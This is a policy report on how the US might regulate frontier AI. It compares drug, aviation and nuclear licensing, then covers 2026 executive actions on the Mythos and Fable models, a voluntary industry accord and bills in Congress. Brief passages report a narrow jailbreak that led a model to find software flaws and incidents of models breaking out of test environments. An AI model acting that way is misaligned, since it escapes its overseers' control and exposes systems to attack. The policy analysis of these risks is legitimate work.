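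Its account of the FDA's incentives is more convincing. Officials take the blame when an approved drug hurts people, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval. Critics call those patients the "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would have the same incentive to delay. The essay adds that large companies can afford lawyers and long reviews, while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. Daniel Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, likewise expects mandatory vetting to do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

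Better evidence on drug lag comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. By these estimates, the old delays did more harm than the additional mistakes under faster review. But the study compared slow reviews with faster ones, so it does not show that patients would be better off with no review. The FDA was slow to approve propranolol, but a few years earlier it had kept thalidomide off the American market.

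The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. Most of the drug's development time goes to research and trials. The FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review a finished application, according to *Certified Safe*. A review that long would still take up a large part of an AI model's useful life, although customers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

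The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that compliance costs could favour large companies, and it suggests lighter requirements for small ones. Dunlop replied to Tech Policy Press that the cost of training already pushes the industry towards a few large firms. A high computing threshold would exempt most other firms.

Juan Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed". He still prefers it to the White House's informal reviews, because a process set up by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

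### When would a review be worth the delay?

The disagreement comes down to a comparison of expected costs. A review pays when

**p × q × H > D**

Here p is the chance that a model would cause a disaster, q is the chance that the review catches the problem, H is the harm avoided, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose p is 1%, q is 50% and D is $2 billion. Then p × q is 0.005, so one review in 200 prevents a disaster. For the review to be worthwhile, H has to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.005, or $400 billion.

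The answer depends on the kind of disaster. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage. A 1-in-200 chance of preventing that is worth $50 million, far less than the delay costs. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid would cost the United States $16 trillion. The same chance of preventing a pandemic on that scale is worth $80 billion, or 40 times the cost of the delay.

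The formula leaves out false alarms. If reviewers also block 5% of safe models, and each mistake costs $10 billion, the harm needed to justify a review rises from $400 billion to about $500 billion. The formula also leaves out the benefit that developers who expect a review may build safer models.

Nobody can measure p well, because no frontier model has caused a disaster of this size. To measure q, researchers would need to know which dangerous models the tests missed. H depends partly on events that nobody has imagined, and it shrinks if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. D is the easiest to estimate, because companies can forecast their lost sales, but the wider benefits of a new model are also speculative.

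*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that analysts first write and refine disaster scenarios systematically, then assign probabilities to them. Governments are already acting without good estimates of the risk. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the threat from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) interprets the meeting as a tacit admission that nobody was prepared.

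### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated testing

*Certified Safe* uses aviation as a comparison partly because of its safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure dates from 2024, before a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. It also excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in 2019. Those were foreign flights, but the FAA had certified the aircraft.

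American law allows the FAA to delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing had given the MAX new software that pushed the plane's nose down if it seemed to be climbing too steeply, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training learned of this only after the first crash. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much.

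The FAA was also slow to use the powers it had kept. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

An AI regulator would have to rely on developers for some of its information, because they know their models best. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous this reliance is when the company also controls what officials hear about later changes, and developers change AI models far more often than Boeing redesigns an airliner. Amodei proposes that a government agency or authorised private evaluators test the models. Employees would then not be judging their own company's product, but the evaluators would still need the developer to tell them what had changed since the test.

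### Nuclear licensing and too much caution

Critics of nuclear regulation usually complain instead that it is too cautious. When officials block or delay a reactor, a coal plant may keep running in its place, and its pollution harms people who are not counted in the nuclear regulator's safety record. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish its reviews of new reactors within 18 months, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026).

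But licensing explains only part of the delay. The Commission took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the builders then took more than 11 years to bring the first into service. Safety rules can slow construction too, but so can bad management and inexperienced suppliers.

Even an 18-month review would be too slow for most AI models. A strict deadline would limit the delay, but it could push officials to approve models they had not properly examined.

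Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may eventually resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes. That would call for a different kind of control. Regulators license reactors by checking whether a design is safe to operate, while controls on bomb material are meant to keep it out of the wrong hands.

The comparisons support different parts of a possible AI regulator:

| Comparison | What it supports | Where it fails |
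|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Companies must produce evidence of safety before they can sell | A molecule stays the same after approval, and most of its possible harms are familiar |
| High-risk medical devices | Checks throughout development and after sale | Devices have narrow uses |
| Aircraft | Officials and companies agree on requirements during development | AI has no comparable set of exact requirements, and the MAX shows the risks of delegation |
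| Nuclear reactors | Permission and security checks before construction | Reactors take years to build and cannot be copied |
| Cars | Companies certify their own products, and officials can order recalls | Nobody can recall a model's weights once copies are circulating |
| Banks | Continuous supervision and tests of extreme scenarios | The tests cover only scenarios that someone has imagined |

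## How did the US government begin reviewing models without a law?

In 2026 the US government gained a say in when companies release frontier models, without a law from Congress. CAISI had already been testing models, but only under voluntary agreements that gave it no control over release. Between April and August, the White House set up a review process by executive order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI delayed a public launch at officials' request.

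### Mythos and the first restricted release

The sequence began on 7 April, when Anthropic chose to announce Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

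Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The company decided who could be trusted with a dangerous model, but within two months the government was asking for a say in that decision.

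The administration debated its response internally for months, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The draft order that President Trump declined to sign in May would have sought access to models 90 days before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, asks for no more than 30 days.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

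The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to design a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
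3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

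Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process unless it was also good at hacking. Like Congress in 1938, the administration regulated the danger that had just caused alarm.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to several possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. If companies do cooperate, federal computers will hold sensitive details about the most powerful models, which would make those computers a target for hackers.

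Only part of the process is voluntary. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the "covered" label, or see and contest the benchmark behind it. This matters most after release, since the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer withheld. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency decides which models are covered, rather than a civilian regulator such as NIST.

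In the Federal Register text, the order's denial that it creates licensing applies only to section 3, which contains the review process. It does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### Eighteen days of export controls

By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a public model built on a more capable cybersecurity system called Mythos 5. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, the UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats a model's safeguards.

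On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The law firm called the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

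The restriction formally allowed Americans to keep using both models. It covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had heard of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. When its staff reviewed a demonstration, they saw the model find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone,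 nobody could release a new frontier model.

This account comes from a company with a lot to lose, and the government offered no technical report that outsiders could use to check it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is based on technical facts.

Officials eased the restrictions in stages. In late June they let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls. In return, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments that included detecting and addressing risks proactively.

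Lutnick's explanations were brief. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export control term for the danger that goods will reach the wrong people. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, he also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Neither explanation identifies a test that Fable failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. Another developer could learn that the government was willing to act, but not how to avoid the same treatment.

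### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of to everyone, as it had planned. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it had shown officials the model's capabilities and was limiting the launch "at their request". OpenAI had also told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

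The delay lasted 12 days. Officials were already influencing releases while the agencies were still designing the review process in the June order, which was due by 1 August.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), among other things, which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last of these had already become a practical problem for the UK AISI in September.

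### The September accord

In public, the administration then put its emphasis on companies checking themselves. On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The signatures are those of Trump and six executives:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI
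- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta

xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX as the signatory. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon took part in the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Zuckerberg had circulated the first draft.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of checks. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will verify that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing. Finally, an independent committee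 of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The mention of hacking was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

All four layers concern a company's oversight of itself. The accord does not give the government access to any model, and a company can release a model before its auditor has reported. The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order, which covers only cyber capabilities, but it is weaker. It sets no penalties and names no government body to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about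 ten people would oversee it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures in the accord.

The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg each described it as a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as a success in its own right and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Outside experts were more doubtful. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing.

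The accord had no timetable until December, when the companies agreed dates with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
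| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the commitments are still voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not yet examined anything.

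### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government's actions between April and August together create a licensing system, although no single action does. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reached much the same conclusion, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The administration's formal answer to fears of an "FDA for AI" is the clause in the June order that disclaims licensing and preclearance. On the day of the accord, Trump also said he would "never stifle" the technology.

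The measures differ in how much choice they leave a developer:

| Measure | Can the developer refuse? | What standard applies? | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | No | None published | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes, formally | None published | None |
| Early access under the June order | Yes | A classified benchmark | None |
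| The September accord | Yes | The company's own controls | None |

In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department demanded an actual licence and cited a legal basis for it, though a court might not accept that basis. But the demand applied only to Anthropic's models and formally concerned foreign access, not release in general.

GPT-5.6 fits the idea of de facto licensing better. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, but the company did so until officials agreed to a wider launch. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but OpenAI explained its decision only by citing its continuing cooperation with the government. It may have complied partly to keep officials' goodwill, or because it shared some of their concerns.

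The evidence supports the limited claim that in June and July 2026, two leading developers needed the government's agreement, in practice, to offer their newest models to everyone. Two disputed releases in one month do not prove that a permanent system exists. Stronger evidence would be a series of later models whose developers also waited for clearance, especially if they would have preferred not to. Outsiders cannot easily look for such a pattern while the framework is secret, and they know about the GPT-5.6 request because OpenAI chose to announce it.

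Even if the arrangement is a form of licensing, it falls short of approval regulation. In June the government had something close to a veto, but there were no known tests for a model to pass. Developers cannot prepare properly for a review when the standard for passing is classified. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which would help if officials did so routinely.

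### Secrecy, arbitrary standards and retaliation

Londoño's main complaint is that nobody outside the government knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the alleged jailbreak from the press.

There is a reason to classify the test material: published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well on the exact questions. It is much harder to see why officials need to hide which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review may last, or how a company can challenge the result.

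Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or they could delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center connects these examples to the Defense Department's fight with Anthropic, ongoing since February, during which the administration has tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

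By Anthropic's account, officials had taken part in testing Fable before its launch. If that is right, the export controls were not a response to a refusal to be tested, and agreeing to be tested gave no protection against them. This weakens the theory that officials were enforcing participation, and both think tanks should have been more careful about the charge of retaliation. Londoño expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse its tests, and the Center describes the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. Anthropic's account strengthens the complaint about arbitrary standards, because a developer that cooperated still could not predict what the government would do. Hostility left over from the Defense Department dispute could also explain the controls, but the public evidence does not settle the matter.

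The two organisations want Congress to replace the arrangement with a law, but they differ on what it should do. The Center would consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño wants a law that confines regulators to significant risks and leaves most development to industry.

### Quick to impose and easy to reverse

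Executive action was much faster than legislation has usually been. The June order came eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos, and the letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. Congress took about six months to pass even the popular car safety law of 1966. If the Fable jailbreak had been as serious as officials apparently feared, no bill could have passed in time to deal with it.

The government can undo such measures just as quickly. It dropped the export controls after 18 days. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A future president could also revoke the June order. Until then, companies still cannot rely on it, because its final section says it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

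A president can also change direction without revoking anything. In May 2026 a senior White House adviser wanted companies to prove their models safe, as drug makers must. In June the Commerce Department required one developer to get an export licence, and by September the president was praising "self-policing". A company that began training a model that spring could not have known which approach would apply when it released the model.

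## What would the bills in Congress create?

By December 2026 members of Congress had drafted several bills that could replace the White House's improvised reviews. The mildest would only give the government time to look at a model before release, while the harshest would make unauthorised development a crime.

Three recent proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A day earlier, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let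 the government block dangerous ones.

### A licence, a government test or an audit

MONITOR would require a licence before any advanced model is released. This is the top rung of the ladder described earlier. Independent verification organisations would test the model, and the government would decide whether to grant the licence. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does, though OpenAI had no legal duty to wait when it delayed GPT-5.6.

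The SAFE draft relies on officials instead of private testers. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which appears to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

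In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy says that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Drug law puts the same burden on manufacturers. (Senator Mark Warner has an unrelated bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery.)

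The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Under that version, large developers would write and publish their own safety frameworks and then have to follow them, and the government would license auditors but not models.

The scope of an audit would depend on the developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that a large developer would need a third party to certify that it complied with its chosen framework. Only a very large developer would need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. A company in the lower tier could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework.

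The July version was stronger on disclosure. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would have required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the four kinds of incident were reportable even if no harm had occurred. The bill would also have created a public register of frontier developers and required Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the private verifiers were still independent of the companies they checked.

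Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill still left developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model. That was a fair description of the ordinary process, but under an emergency exception the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Access periods, compulsory tests and permits

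Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a lighter system in July. His package includes the Secure AI Act, which would make developers give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That would make the voluntary access in the June executive order mandatory. Access alone would not let the NSA stop a release, so if the agency found a serious danger, it would have to rely on persuasion or another law.

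Bill text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would also have the Commerce Secretary set up an AI Risk Board inside NIST within 90 days. The bill defines a frontier model by what the model can do, or could do after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that falls below a computing threshold. But someone may have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computing power training will use before it starts.

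Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2025, well before the others. It would require the Energy Department to start a testing programme within 90 days and would fine developers that do not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that participation would be compulsory for developers above a computing threshold.

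It is less clear how a model would pass. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a system could not enter commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria. But the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the programme's purpose as giving Congress evidence for future oversight. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for a permanent system, which could include licences or a new agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options even include nationalisation.

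The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies would need a permit from the department to work on "advanced" AI short of superintelligence. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the department's secretary would define "advanced", could adjust the threshold as the technology changed, and would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure.

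### The proposals compared

Dashes mark details that the main summaries of a bill leave out. Asterisks mark details from the July version of FRONTIER, which may have changed.

| | MONITOR | SAFE draft | FRONTIER | Warner package | Hawley–Blumenthal | Ban Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Advanced models | Frontier models | Over 10²⁶ operations* | Models capable of seriously risky tasks | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Advanced" AI, as the secretary defines it |
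| **Who tests** | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers | NSA | Energy Department, with some outside evaluators | New department, with access to all facilities |
| **Who decides on release** | Commerce regulator | Commerce Secretary can block | Developer, unless Commerce blocks | Developer, after giving access | Energy Department | New department |
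| **After a failed test** | No approval, no release | Secretary can block release | Commerce can block a dangerous model | No block under the access rule itself | No sale until the model meets the criteria | No permit |
| **Penalties** | — | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties | Up to $1 million per violation per day* | — | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, 10-year industry bans |
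| **State law** | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | — | — | — |
| **Start** | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Rules due in 180 days* | Board within 90 days | Testing programme within 90 days | — |

The July FRONTIER text caps fines at $1 million a day for each violation, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes $1 million a day the minimum. A leading developer could afford FRONTIER's maximum for a single violation. If it expected to lose $2 billion by holding back a model, it could pay $1 million a day for five years and still come out ahead. FRONTIER's penalties would rise if officials counted several violations, and a Commerce order to stop would be harder to treat as a business expense. The Ban Superintelligence Act would threaten individuals with 20-year prison sentences, which their employer could not take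 on for them.

The bills' treatment of state law has changed quickly. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that this preemption would begin immediately, although the private auditing market would take years to develop. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models. The three Commerce proposals now leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer could therefore satisfy the federal regulator and still break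 a stricter law in California.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model in March. It wants its own researchers to start using the model in April and plans to sell it in June. Testers find that the model can break into hospital networks and that its safeguards fail often enough to worry them. This example assumes that each law is fully in force and that the July details of FRONTIER still apply.

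**Under MONITOR**, the developer would reach the compulsory gate in June, and an independent verifier would report the problem. The regulator could then refuse approval, but the model would stay off the market even if the regulator did nothing. The approval requirement that Hashim and colleagues describe applies only to release, however, so it would not stop the company's researchers from using the model in April. They might have used it for two months before the government decided.

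**Under SAFE**, government evaluators would test the model before the researchers started using it. They could discover the hacking ability in April and check it against the federal standards. They would test the model again before the June release, which the Commerce Secretary could then block. If the model met the standards and the Secretary did nothing, the developer could go ahead. SAFE is therefore weaker than MONITOR when officials are slow, but stronger when a model is dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it.

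**Under FRONTIER**, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safety practices were adequate. The developer would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, then use its own framework to decide on the June release. It could conclude that better safeguards made the release acceptable. The Commerce Secretary could overrule that decision, and an emergency order could stop even the internal use in April.

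However, the emergency power might not fit this model. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One attack that disabled a large hospital system could qualify. Twenty attacks that each cost $60 million would do $1.2 billion in damage, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

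An emergency order also works only if the developer can shut the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. The requirement would help with a model on the company's own servers, but not with copies of stolen weights.

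### SAFE's 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months later. If a president signed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, two months before the presidential election. A model released soon after the signing could be out of date before the first compulsory test.

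Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three Commerce bills, but they call the delay its biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid because officials cannot test a model against standards that nobody has written. A later section considers how quickly the government could hire the evaluators.

In the meantime, the Secretary would have a strong power but little information about when to use it. Without evaluators inside the companies, he would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, company disclosures and intelligence reports. The Commerce Department was in a similar position when it restricted Fable. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to give CAISI access immediately and setting safety standards later. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill roughly follows this sequence, with testing soon after enactment and a plan for permanent rules within a year.

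### Limits on how fast models improve

SAFE's most unusual provisions deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The draft would let CAISI require a company to set and stay within limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

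In a hypothetical case, a company might promise that no new model would use more than three times the computing power of its last one without further review. Officials could check this fairly easily from data-centre records. But better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power, so capping it would not reliably limit capabilities. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but the company and CAISI would have to agree on a measure that the company could not easily game.

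CAISI would also have to define what makes human oversight meaningful. A rule could require a person to approve every major experiment, but the approval would mean little if that person signed off on hundreds of AI-written proposals a day.

Drug and aircraft regulators have no comparable general power. The FDA, for example, does not limit how much better a company's next medicine may be. The proposed limits would regulate the development process as well as the finished model. But the draft lets CAISI decide whether to use them, so CAISI could set no limits if it opposed slowing AI development.

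A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop later models. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The bill would not slow any developer, but monitoring would give CAISI evidence for setting limits later.

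### A department, a Commerce body or a board

The main institutional choice is between a new department, a body inside Commerce, and a board with a narrower role.

The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence borrows most from nuclear regulation. Its permits resemble those a company needs before building a reactor, while its ban on superintelligence is closer to the controls on bomb material. A department could have its own budget and concentrate on AI, but it would start without experienced staff or established procedures. It also would not be independent of the White House, because the president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary.

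Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would use the existing Energy Department, which inherited laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission and has long experience with secret and dangerous technology. The bill postpones the choice of a permanent regulator, and the plan due within 360 days could recommend a new agency.

A Commerce regulator could build on CAISI's testing and the department's experience of enforcing export controls. The three Commerce bills add powers with different origins:

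- MONITOR follows the 1962 drug law, which made companies wait for approval.
- SAFE combines blocking power, as in the 1938 drug law, with something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing inspectors at power plants.
- FRONTIER is closer to financial auditing, in which private firms do the checking and a public authority oversees the auditors.

Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because one of its main jobs is to help American companies sell their products. The Commerce bills would have one department both promote and regulate the industry, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did. A separate office with its own legal duties could reduce the conflict.

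Warner's AI Risk Board would also sit in Commerce, but inside NIST, which mostly develops measurements and voluntary standards. That location would suit a body that identifies risks and advises on them. The NSA access in his package follows the June order, which also relies on an intelligence agency's technical skills. Congress could set up this arrangement faster than a department, and it would threaten companies less, but the agencies could find a dangerous model without having the authority to stop it.

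Commerce is the practical choice if Congress wants blocking power soon, because the department already has both a testing body and an enforcement arm. But a regulator within Commerce would be harder to make independent. SAFE would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, who restricted Fable in June without publishing a standard. The draft would at least require the government to set safety standards, which developers and courts could use to judge his later decisions.

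## Why has Congress not passed one, and what are the odds now?

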